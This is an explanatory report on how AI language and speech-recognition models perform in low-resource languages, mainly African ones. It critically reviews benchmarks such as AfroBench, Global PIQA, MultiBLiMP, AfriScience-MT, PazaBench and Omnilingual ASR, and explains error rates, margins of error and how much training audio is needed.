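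A few years earlier, models did much worse on translated exams in African languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports scores on a school science test in English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 percent in English, 62.1 in Swahili, 27.3 in Yoruba and 6.1 in Amharic. Guessing among four options gets about 25 percent, so the Amharic score probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, scored 93.9 percent in English, 42.7 in Amharic and 58.5 in Hausa, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 26.1.

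*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), which later added 2024 models, is the broadest record of that period. It collects 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and compares results directly with English on seven tasks and 14 languages. Three of the seven tasks (logical inference, exam questions and school mathematics) come from IrokoBench, a 2024 benchmark of 16 African languages. In the English comparison, GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than in the African languages, and the gap was more than 40 points for Gemma 2 27B, the best model with public weights. Where training data existed, fine-tuned smaller models often beat both proprietary LLMs and those with public weights.

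AfroBench includes translation and other tasks that MMLU lacks, so its 25 points and Fable's 1.5 percent aren't directly comparable. Still, Haiku is the weakest of Anthropic's current models, and its 13 percent shortfall in Yoruba is much smaller than the 2024 gaps. For the African languages with the most text, the gap on exams has narrowed a great deal.

### Questions that native speakers wrote

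A translated exam keeps the original's subject matter. Much of MMLU comes from American courses and licensing exams, so the Yoruba version mainly tests whether a model can read questions in Yoruba, since the model could have learned the material from English text. The English questions have also been public for years, and a model that has seen them may recognise a translation.

*Global PIQA* (2025), which now includes results for models from 2026, avoids much of this problem. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed questions about everyday life in 141 language varieties, mostly in languages they speak themselves. They worked in 146 groups, 128 of which drafted their questions without an LLM. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Some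 groups tried LLMs for first drafts, but the two that reported how many they rejected threw out 78 and 85 percent of the drafts.

The benchmark has two parts. In the non-parallel part, each of 136 varieties has its own 100 questions with two possible answers each, so random guessing scores 50 percent. About 60 percent of these questions involve local foods, customs or other culturally specific things. The parallel part has the same 103 questions in 131 varieties, with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Two English speakers wrote the parallel questions to be as free of local culture as possible, Gemini translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations.

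Even some of these plain questions didn't translate into every variety. The organisers dropped one about sugar because at least 25 varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve". They dropped two about compass directions from the Ekpeye version because Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east or west.

Some commercial models scored above 90 percent on average in both parts. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 82.4 percent on the parallel part. It averaged 88.1 percent for European languages and 60.5 percent for languages of sub-Saharan Africa. With languages grouped by Joshi and colleagues' classes instead, it scored 91.0 percent in high-resource languages and 75.0 percent in low-resource ones.

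The averages hide a few languages in which every model did badly. The next table shows the highest score any model reached in ten of them. The "above guessing" columns rescale that score so that guessing is 0% and a perfect result is 100%, which makes the two parts easier to compare.

| Language | Parallel (guessing 25%) | Above guessing | Non-parallel (guessing 50%) | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
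| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |
| Zarma | – | – | 79% | 58% |
| Sundanese | – | – | 70% | 40% |
| Meitei Manipuri | – | – | 63% | 26% |
| Burushaski | – | – | 59% | 18% |

The results for Lingala and Plateau Malagasy show why both parts are useful. The best models understand the languages well enough to answer general questions but do much worse on questions about local life, which they could not have learned from English text. However, a different group wrote each language's non-parallel questions, so their difficulty varies between languages, and Isoko's 96 percent may mean only that its questions were easy.

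Native speakers' corrections to the machine translations are a separate sign of how well models write these languages. The speakers changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. These three languages had the most changes and have some of the lowest scores in the table.

With only 100 questions per language, luck has a large effect on each score. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a score p on n questions is:

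margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80 percent on 100 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.078), so the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. When a model scores around 80 percent in two languages, with 100 questions in each, the margin on the difference is about 11 points. A model that gets 84 percent in one language and 76 in the other may therefore be equally good at both. On MMLU's 14,000 questions, the margin for a score of 80 percent is about 0.7 points.

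Guessing could produce Ekpeye's 33 percent, especially since that score is the best among many models, and the best of many guessers will usually beat 25 percent. There is thus no good evidence that any of the tested models can answer these questions in Ekpeye. Idoma's 37 percent is only slightly harder to attribute to luck. The regional averages are more reliable because they pool many languages, and the gap of nearly 28 points between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa is far too large to be chance.

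The commercial models in this comparison include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each company has since released stronger models, which may score higher in Ekpeye and Idoma.

### Grammar

Commonsense questions test knowledge of both the world and the language. MultiBLiMP tests only one part of grammar, the agreement of subjects with their verbs and participles. Its developers automatically generated 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages from text that linguists had annotated. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

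Chen and Jumelet ran the test on six families of open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family they compared the base model, straight after pretraining, with the post-trained version. The figures below are averages for the largest model in each family.

| Tier, by tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base model | After post-training | Loss in points | Loss as share of margin above 50% |
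|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1–100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million–1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

A model that reliably got about 31 percent of the pairs right and guessed at random on the rest would score 65.3 percent on average. To match the top tier, it would need to get about 96 percent right reliably.

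The bottom tier poorly represents the small languages people speak today. About ten of its 36 languages are dead, including Gothic, Hittite, Phrygian and Ancient Egyptian, but dead languages don't always lower the average. The base version of Gemma 3 27B gets 97.3 percent of the Middle French pairs right, presumably because it knows modern French, but only 51.7 percent in Erzya, a living language of Russia. Some test sets are also tiny. Warlpiri, an Australian language, has 12 pairs and Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil, has 9, so one lucky guess raises the Tupinambá score by 11 points. Yet both count as much in the average as Church Slavonic, which has 4,166 pairs.

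MultiBLiMP covers only agreement, so it does not test vocabulary or word order. It also cannot test much in languages that mark little agreement.

### Does post-training cost small languages most?

Post-training draws mainly on large languages, so it might push out what a model knew of the small ones. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it does, and that the loss is greatest for low-resource languages. Their figures support the second claim only in relative terms. The bottom tier loses the fewest points, 2.8 against 3.3 to 4.2 in the other tiers. But it started only about 15 points above guessing, so it loses 18 percent of that margin, compared with 7 percent in the top tier.

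Chen and Jumelet also tracked individual items, which gives stronger evidence. In Gemma 4 31B, post-training reversed 25.4 percent of the base model's correct answers on bottom-tier pairs and 8.0 percent on top-tier pairs. Guessing explains some of the difference, because a base model that guesses gets half its pairs right by luck, and a post-trained version that guesses again will miss half of those. Chen and Jumelet therefore compared pairs on which the base model had been equally confident. In all six families, the odds of losing a pair were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top tier.

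The loss varies greatly between model families. TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, lost 1.4 percent of its margin above guessing, while Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9 percent. Model size doesn't explain the difference. None of the developers has published its post-training method, so Chen and Jumelet couldn't find the cause.

Some of the loss may come from how Chen and Jumelet measured it. They scored base models on plain sentences but put the same sentences inside a chat format for the post-trained models. That format normally contains a request followed by a reply, and a bare sentence is neither, so the probabilities may be less meaningful there. When they instead asked the models which of two sentences was correct, the average fell only from 70.1 percent before post-training to 69.6 after. Gemma 4, which had the biggest loss when scored by probabilities, fell from 84.4 to 82.3.

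Asking a model for its answer has a weakness too, because it also tests how well the model follows instructions. After post-training, the largest Llama model scored 57.3 percent when asked and 79.2 percent when scored by its probabilities. So post-training changes how a model expresses what it knows of a language and may also remove some of that knowledge, but these tests can't fully separate the two effects.

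### Prompting in English

Speakers of small languages can usually write to a chatbot in their own language or in English. Chen and Jumelet tested a simple version of this choice by putting a short introduction before each sentence, such as "The following is a sentence in German", in English or in the sentence's own language. The base models averaged 81.9 percent without an introduction, 83.6 percent with one in English and 84.0 percent with one in the sentence's own language.

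Chen and Jumelet stress the benefit of an introduction written in the language itself, which was largest for low-resource languages. But on average an English introduction brought about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which language to expect. Writing the introduction in that language adds only 0.4 points. For 14 of the languages, including Gothic and Hittite, a full translation of the introduction was not possible, so Chen and Jumelet used a shorter phrase.

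The round trip through translation that Zamir and colleagues use for the smallest languages is a longer version of the English route. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared direct questioning in Kazakh and Mongolian with a version of this round trip in which a single LLM does every step. Eight LLMs answered 50 questions in their own words, and another LLM graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness against a reference sheet. The models averaged 90.7 percent in English, 76.9 in Kazakh and 74.0 in Mongolian.

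Aya Expanse, also from Cohere, accounts for more than half of the average gap between English and Kazakh. It scored 82.3 percent in English but 15.7 in Kazakh and 4.7 in Mongolian. It often failed in Kazakh because it wrote Kyrgyz, a related language. The other seven models average 91.9 percent in English, 85.6 in Kazakh and 83.9 in Mongolian. Excluding Aya Expanse therefore shrinks the gap with English from 13.8 to about 6 points for Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8 for Mongolian. The gaps are only 4 to 5 points for the five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

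Going through English made little difference. The five English-centred models scored about one point lower, while the two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 2.2 points higher in Kazakh and 4.3 points higher in Mongolian. With 50 questions and a single grader, gains of that size could easily be noise. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that already does much of its reasoning in English gains nothing from being told to, and each extra translation step can introduce errors.

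Beibitkhan also warns of a "fluency illusion", in which answers in small languages read well but are wrong. The Kazakh results support this only weakly, since fluency fell almost as much as accuracy (11 points against 13). Still, Mongolian answers averaged 87.5 percent for fluency and 62.7 percent for accuracy, so readers can't rely on good prose as a sign of a correct answer. The same is true in English, where fluency was 100 percent and accuracy 78.5 percent.

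### Translation

Answering four-option multiple-choice questions only requires a model to understand a language, while translating into the language requires writing it. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe et al., 2026) measured both abilities in Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and Zulu. Science communicators wrote plain-language English summaries of 230 research papers, and professional translators translated them into each language, coining scientific terms where none existed.

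Their main measure is a version of COMET adapted to African languages. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Higher scores are better, but a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the sentences are right. The table averages the scores over the six languages. The "better prompt" has ten worked examples and differently worded instructions.

| Model | Prompt | From English | Into English |
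|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Better prompt | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No examples | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Better prompt | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No examples | 37.8 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Better prompt | 39.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Better prompt | 36.3 | 57.6 |

Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from 2024, shows the difference between reading and writing most clearly. The better prompt raised its scores for translation into English by 22 points, but its scores for translation from English by less than 2. It can work out much of what a Hausa sentence means, but it can't write a good one, even with the better prompt. With that prompt, the two commercial models translate nearly equally well in both directions. Without it, GPT-5.4 loses more than 6 points when it writes in the African languages, and more than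 10 in Yoruba.

COMET can score poor translations too highly. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that three small open models wrote fluent text that strayed from the original. This text got fairly good COMET scores but poor scores on chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. On whole documents, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both averaged only 48.3, although scores for documents and single sentences may not be on the same scale. After fine-tuning, a much smaller dedicated translation model came within about one point of both on single sentences.

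These six languages together have more than 200 million native speakers. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 LLMs on translation between English and 43 much smaller Ghanaian languages, 42 of which no major multilingual translation benchmark had covered. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with a BLEU of 24.6 and a chrF of 29.2, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, scored 16.5 and 25.3. Mistral 7B had the lowest BLEU, 4.2, but still had a chrF of 19.9. Any two texts share many short runs of characters, so a chrF near 20 probably means very little, and the best model scored only about nine points higher.

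The scores also varied a lot between languages, and no model had both a high average and similar scores across all 43. With BLEU and chrF combined and averaged over all the models, Siwu scored 25.7 and Nkonya 11.7. Siwu has few speakers, yet it scored higher than Twi (21.8), the best-known of the 43.

All test sentences came from the Bible, the only text available in all 43 languages, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle news, health advice or conversation. Some models had probably been trained on some of these translations, which would raise their scores. Moore and colleagues suspect that differences in the quality of the Bible translations explain part of the ranking. Nobody rated the output by hand. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

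### Why the tests disagree

Fable 5.2's near-equality in Yoruba and the failure of every tested model in Ekpeye are both believable, because the tests measure different skills. An exam question offers four answers, and a model can often pick the right one with only a rough understanding of the question. A chatbot asked for a letter to a landlord in Hausa has to write the text itself. Gemma 2 9B would be far better at explaining such a letter in English than at writing it. Commercial models have closed much of this gap in languages such as Hausa and Zulu, but exam results in a language still don't measure how well a model writes it.

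The choice of languages probably matters even more. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that don't rely on machine translation. Researchers can test a language only if they can find someone to write or check the questions, which leaves out the languages with the fewest resources. Global PIQA recruited hundreds of volunteers through online communities, grassroots groups and personal contacts, yet it covers only about 2 percent of the world's languages. The four languages with the lowest scores on its parallel questions, Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, are all Nigerian. That probably reflects who volunteered more than anything about Nigeria, and models may do just as badly in hundreds of untested languages.

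Larger models also score higher, but mostly in languages that models already handle to some extent. Haiku 5.5 scores 13 percent lower in Yoruba than in English, and Fable 5.2 only 1.5 percent lower. On Global PIQA, accuracy rose with the size of open-weight models up to about 30 to 40 billion parameters and then levelled off. In the bottom tier of MultiBLiMP, size made very little difference. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 62.1 percent, and Gemma 4 31B, about nine times as large, scored 68.6 percent. A headline result for a company's best model can therefore mislead a clinic or school that can only afford a small one.

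When a language has no benchmark, a model can be tested on translation instead, which requires only a set of sentences with good translations. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* compared the two approaches for 14 models, using nine benchmarks and seven measures of translation quality. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the typical correlation between translation scores and benchmark scores was between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model that translates a language badly will therefore usually do badly on other tasks in it.

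But the correlation comes from languages that already have benchmarks, and may not hold as well for those that don't. It also shows only which languages a model handles better than others, and the model could still make too many mistakes to be useful in a language that ranks above most others. For many of the smallest languages, the only ready-made translations are of the Bible, and a model that has memorised verses could pass a test built from them without being able to translate anything else. A few hundred newly translated sentences on everyday subjects would be a better test, and would take a speaker days rather than months.

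## Benchmarks of speech recognition

Many low-resource languages have far more speakers than readers. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) notes that such languages often have few written texts and no standard spelling. Recorded folktales and political speeches have to be transcribed before anyone can search or subtitle them. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) can do this, and it also lets people dictate messages or use a phone without reading. On a benchmark of 39 African languages, the best of 52 open models gets about a third of the words wrong in a typical language, and more than half wrong on unscripted speech.

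### From sound to text

A transcription model first cuts a recording into short overlapping slices. In Omnilingual ASR, a family of models that Meta released in November 2025, each slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 20. An encoder turns each slice into a vector that also reflects the sounds around it. Keren and colleagues pretrained the Omnilingual ASR encoder on 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts. They hid stretches of audio and trained the encoder to distinguish the hidden sound from 100 wrong ones.

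The next step turns the vectors into letters. The method that needs less computation is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which gives every slice one letter or a blank, merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks. The slices f, e, e, d become "fed", while f, e, blank, e, d become "feed". CTC is fast because it processes all the slices at once. The other method, which Whisper uses, has a decoder that writes one token at a time, based on the audio and the text it has already written. The decoder learns which words usually follow which, so it can predict an unclear word, but it can also write words that nobody spoke.

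A speech-language model passes the audio vectors to a general LLM together with an instruction such as "Transcribe the audio into text". Omnilingual has a CTC version and a version with an LLM-style decoder. The second version only transcribes, so it is not a speech-language model in the usual sense, although some benchmarks classify it as one.

An n-gram model can help choose between candidate transcripts. The software multiplies the two models' probabilities, with an exponent α that sets how much the n-gram model counts:

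score = P(transcript given the audio) × P(transcript in the n-gram model)^α

Suppose the audio model gives "the river fad" a probability of 0.4 and "the river fed" 0.3, while the n-gram model gives them 0.0001 and 0.04. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the software picks "fed". The n-gram model needs only text, which costs much less than transcribed recordings. But it favours common words over rare ones, even when the speaker said the rare word.

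### Fifty-two models in 39 African languages

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tests 52 models on 199,438 recordings of read, broadcast and conversational speech from six public collections. The models are grouped as encoder-only (mostly using CTC), encoder-decoder (including Whisper) or LLM-based (speech-language models and the LLM-style Omnilingual models). Speed is the number of hours of audio a model transcribes in one hour on a single high-end graphics processor.

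| Model type | Models | Median character error rate | Median WER | Median speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | 16 | 50% | 103% | 451 |
| LLM-based | 13 | 63% | 104% | 17 |
| Encoder-decoder | 23 | 81% | 99% | 116 |

A WER of around 100 percent means the typical model of every type failed completely. Most of the 52 models never learned these languages, and Muchai and colleagues class 19 as English-only. Only eleven models have a median character error rate of 20 percent or less, and all eleven belong to Omnilingual or MMS, two Meta families built for more than a thousand languages. The next best model has a median of 46 percent.

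The averages by type therefore depend heavily on which models are in each group. Without the English-only models, the encoder-only type does better than the LLM-based type, but all six remaining encoder-only models are from Omnilingual or MMS. The trade-off between accuracy and speed is clearer in individual models. The last column gives the time each model would need to transcribe a 1,000-hour radio archive.

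| Model | Character error rate | WER | Speed | Time for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual 7B, LLM-style decoder | 9% | 34% | 7.5 | 133 hours |
| Omnilingual 7B, CTC | 11% | 39% | 128 | 7.8 hours |
| Omnilingual 300M, CTC | 16% | 54% | 639 | 1.6 hours |
| MMS 1B | 16% | 52% | 304 | 3.3 hours |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B Instruct (speech-language model) | 77% | 104% | 17 | 57 hours |
| Whisper large-v3 | 81% | 98% | 54 | 19 hours |
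| Parakeet 0.6B | 48% | 97% | 2,182 | 27 minutes |

Replacing Omnilingual's LLM-style decoder with CTC makes the largest model 17 times faster and adds five errors per hundred words. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for an archive that people will search by keyword. Muchai and colleagues present Parakeet, an Nvidia model, as a sign that a fast design need not lose much accuracy, but Parakeet makes 97 errors per hundred words, which is too inaccurate to support that claim.

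All 52 models have public weights, so PazaBench has no results for commercial systems such as Gemini.

### Omnilingual ASR on other people's recordings

Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had no speech recognition before. Meta's announcement reports a character error rate below 10 percent for 78 percent of them. The success rate depends on how much transcribed audio Keren and colleagues had for training:

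| Transcribed audio | Languages | Character error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

A character error rate of 10 percent is a lenient threshold. The largest Omnilingual model has a rate of 9 percent on PazaBench and still gets about a third of the words wrong. Much of the evidence also comes from easy recordings. MMS-Lab, the test set that covers more than a thousand of the languages, consists mainly of religious readings by a few speakers per language. In one experiment, an Omnilingual model had a character error rate of 2.9 percent on MMS-Lab and 20.3 percent on recordings that Meta commissioned from speakers in other communities, though the languages in the two sets differ.

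Keren and colleagues also measured how much a model gains when its training and test data come from the same collection. They trained a smaller model with and without FLEURS, a set of read sentences. Its character error rate on FLEURS was 12.0 percent with that data and 21.0 percent without it. For Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the rates were 19.6 and 33.5 percent. Omnilingual's training data includes material from at least five of PazaBench's six collections, so its 34 percent WER on PazaBench is probably lower than it would be on recordings from collections outside its training data.

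Independent tests support this. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde et al., 2026) tested models on WAXAL, a newer collection in which speakers of 19 African languages describe pictures in their own words. The largest Omnilingual model averaged a WER of 52.3 percent, ranging from 21.8 percent in Malagasy to 85.2 percent in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. On the 16 languages that MMS also covers, the two models tied at 47.8 percent, although MMS is older and about a seventh of the size. Fine-tuning on the WAXAL recordings cut the average WER of a small Omnilingual model with the LLM-style decoder to 31.5 percent.

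Omnilingual scored 34.1 percent in Amharic, far better than its average. Muchai and colleagues had concluded that script can matter more than the amount of training data, partly because Amharic and Arabic had very high character error rates. But many of their 52 models can output only Latin letters, so they get almost every Amharic character wrong regardless of the audio.

*Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tests 37 models on one hour of studio audio of one man reading the Malian constitution. A model built for Bambara had the lowest word error rate (WER), 46.8 percent. MMS scored 61.1 percent, Omnilingual's largest model scored 62.6 percent, and every version of Whisper exceeded 100 percent. The recording is clean, but the vocabulary is formal and legal, so the test shows little about how well the models transcribe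 conversation.

Meta also offers an Omnilingual model that adapts to a new language from a few transcribed examples, without any training. On 32 languages that Keren and colleagues had kept out of training, ten examples brought the character error rate to 14.4 percent, against 26.3 percent for the best model without examples. Olufemi and colleagues gave the model ten examples in each of seven languages. It did better than a small Omnilingual model without examples, but its WER was on average 19 points higher than the small model's after fine-tuning on each language.

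### Speech-language models across language families

*LoASR-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's speech-language models with Whisper and an older encoder in 25 languages from nine families. Many of the languages, including Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin, are not low-resource. The table below gives the results for five Indian languages. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on Common Voice recordings, and the second column shows how much audio they had.

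| Language | Training audio | Whisper medium, WER | Qwen2-Audio after fine-tuning, WER | Qwen3-Omni, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 1 hour | 33% | 113% | 71% |
| Malayalam | 1 hour | 56% | 46% | 85% |
| Assamese | 2.7 hours | 25% | 8% | 57% |
| Punjabi | 4 hours | 63% | 9% | 77% |
| Bengali | 54 hours | 34% | 24% | 12% |

Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion parameters, beat Whisper in Bengali but did worse than Whisper in the four languages with the least audio. Four hours of training reduced Qwen2-Audio's WER in Punjabi from 231 percent to 9 percent. This result is surprisingly good and may partly reflect the test, because small Common Voice collections often have few speakers.

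Chen and colleagues conclude that models do better in languages with Latin script. For Qwen3-Omni, the average error rate is 26 percent for Latin scripts and 38 percent for the others. But the Latin figure is a character error rate and the other is a word error rate, which is usually higher because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. In Olufemi and colleagues' tests, the character error rate was 17 percent of the word error rate in Shona and 43 percent in Tigrinya. At those ratios, a character error rate of 26 percent would correspond to a word error rate well above 38 percent, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

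The paper's test of prompts has a similar problem. Qwen3-Omni's error fell in 11 languages and rose in 11 when the prompt named the language instead of giving a general instruction, although the paper reports that it fell in most languages. The error rose in ten of the eleven languages with Latin script and fell in ten of the eleven others. This split by script suggests that the units were mixed up. The paper labels the same general-instruction scores as character error rates in one table and as word error rates in another, so the scores for the two prompts may not be comparable.

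### How much audio is enough

Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. The non-profit CLEAR Global combined their results with those of other teams and fitted a curve, on which each doubling of the training audio cuts WER by 19.2 percent. After n doublings:

WER = starting WER × 0.808ⁿ

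Akera and colleagues' model had a WER of 12.5 percent after 50 hours. Reaching 200 hours takes two doublings, so the formula predicts a WER of 12.5 × 0.808² = 8.2 percent. Reaching 1,000 hours takes 4.3 doublings from 50, which gives 5.0 percent. The next table compares these predictions with the actual results.

| Training audio | Predicted WER | Actual WER |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | (starting point) | 12.5% |
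| 100 hours | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| 200 hours | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 500 hours | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 hours | 5.0% | 7.7% |

Beyond 50 hours, each doubling of the training data actually cut WER by only 7 to 13 percent. Someone using the formula to reach a 5 percent WER would collect 1,000 hours and miss the target by almost three percentage points. CLEAR Global stresses that the formula is only illustrative because it is based on few languages and models. Fine-tuning on the first hour of data raised WER from 44.4 to 47.6 percent, although it lowered the character error rate from 25 to 17 percent.

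Transcript quality also matters. A model trained on about 140 hours of Kikuyu never got below 25 percent WER. In samples of the model's training data, CLEAR Global found missing transcripts, unexplained tags and letters such as ũ stored in two different ways. Akera and colleagues examined the 2,187 test clips on which another Kikuyu model, trained on 270 hours, had a WER of at least 40 percent. Simple automatic rules flagged faulty or unclear reference transcripts in 38.6 percent of these clips, so some of the output counted as wrong may have been correct.

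The type of speech can matter more than the number of hours of training data. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four models in 13 languages. With 50 hours of read speech, all four reached a WER below 4 percent in Afrikaans and below 10 percent in Xhosa. In Akan, where the recordings are conversations about finance, their WER was still 28 to 31 percent after 100 hours. One of the four, W2v-BERT, reached 7.9 percent in Zulu with 50 hours. On the Zulu recordings that CLEAR Global describes, a model of the same kind still had a WER of 16.3 percent after 250 hours.

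### Adding an n-gram model

Nahabwe and colleagues also tested whether a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, improves the transcripts. They trained one such model per language on 1.7 to 62 million words of text and combined it with two encoder models, XLS-R and W2v-BERT. The table gives WER for six languages at the largest amount of training audio.

| Language | Audio | XLS-R alone | XLS-R with 5-gram | W2v-BERT alone | W2v-BERT with 5-gram |
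|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 200 hours | 40.5% | 17.4% | 39.8% | 16.3% |
| Swahili | 400 hours | 11.4% | 6.6% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Akan | 100 hours | 28.0% | 26.8% | 30.3% | 28.1% |
| Shona | 100 hours | 25.8% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 9.3% |
| Lingala | 100 hours | 18.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 22.7% |
| Bemba | 100 hours | 42.5% | 58.5% | 36.2% | 26.3% |

In Luganda, the 5-gram model removed more than half of the errors. Without it, XLS-R had a character error rate of only 7.8 percent, so most of its wrong words were off by only a few characters, and a model trained on common Luganda word sequences can correct many of these. Test sentences in the 5-gram model's training text would also produce a large gain, and Nahabwe and colleagues describe no check for that.

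They attribute the losses to text that doesn't match the speech, such as news articles paired with conversation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in Shona, Lingala and Bemba the same 5-gram model made XLS-R worse and W2v-BERT better on the same recordings. Another possible cause is that α was too high for XLS-R.

An n-gram model adds very little to a model that already has a strong decoder. Keren and colleagues added n-gram models to the largest Omnilingual model, which lowered its character error rate by 0.1 to 0.2 points on FLEURS but not at all on a set of eight mostly large European languages. N-gram models are therefore most useful with CTC models, which are also the type that runs on cheap hardware. On a single processor thread, Olufemi and colleagues' small CTC model ran four times faster than real time, while the version with an LLM-style decoder took four to five minutes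 to transcribe each minute of speech.

### What word error rate hides

Diallo and colleagues suggest that transcription services typically need a WER below 10 percent and voice assistants need one below 15 percent. Those thresholds make sense only if a wrong word is a real mistake, which isn't always true in languages with long words or unstandardized spelling. In one Bambara clip of seven words, a model made six word errors but got only 5.9 percent of the characters wrong. It had split compounds such as *kiiritigɛfanga*, "judicial power", in two. Each split counts as two errors, a wrong word and an extra one, though a reader would barely notice it.

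Every model that Olufemi and colleagues tested on Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, had a word error rate (WER) of at least 69 percent, even after fine-tuning. Treating certain similar vowel letters as the same lowered the WER by 10 to 13 points, so missed vowel distinctions caused some of the errors, but most remained.

Switching between languages makes spelling more ambiguous. Bambara speakers in Mali often mix in French, and a transcriber might write a French word in French or Bambara spelling. WER counts any spelling that differs from the reference as an error. Diallo and colleagues' test contains no French, so its scores don't show how often these mismatches would occur in ordinary conversation.

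A single WER also says little about other kinds of speech. Olufemi and colleagues tested the largest Omnilingual model on both read sentences from FLEURS and unscripted speech from WAXAL:

| Language | Read sentences, WER | Unscripted speech, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 12.1% | 35.3% |
| Amharic | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| Shona | 15.2% | 25.4% |
| Fula | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Luganda | 41.6% | 31.9% |
| Oromo | 59.8% | 44.6% |

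Read speech was easier to recognise than unscripted speech in four languages, by up to 23 points. It was harder in Luganda and Oromo, though the Oromo figure for read speech comes from only 41 clips. MMS showed almost the same gap in Luganda, which suggests that the recordings or their transcripts are the cause. Fine-tuning on one kind of speech can also make a model worse at the other. After training on unscripted speech, a small Omnilingual model did worse on read sentences in five of the six languages.

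Fluent errors are the most dangerous because readers may believe them, whereas they can often correct misspellings. WER does not capture this difference. If a speaker says five words, a transcript with five misspellings and a transcript with five unrelated but correctly spelled words both have a WER of 100 percent. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Whisper model on Luganda without specifying the input language. For 124 of 638 test clips, it produced long passages of English, more than three times the length of the correct transcript. For one Bambara clip, two versions of Whisper produced Arabic script and a third produced a long row of sixes.

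Decoders can also repeat the same text in a loop. In one Soga clip, a Whisper model began correctly and then repeated the word "emiti" more than 100 times. Such loops affected 1.2 percent of clips with the smallest Whisper model, 0.6 percent with a larger one, and almost none with CTC models, which can output at most one token per slice of audio. Software can easily detect a loop, but detecting a plausible invented sentence usually requires someone to listen to the recording.

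### Differences between groups of speakers

An overall WER can hide a large gap between groups. If three quarters of the words in a test come from men, and a model has a WER of 15 percent for men and 35 percent for women, its overall WER is 20 percent. To find such gaps, researchers need recordings labelled by gender, age or dialect, with enough speakers in each group that one person's voice or microphone doesn't determine the result.

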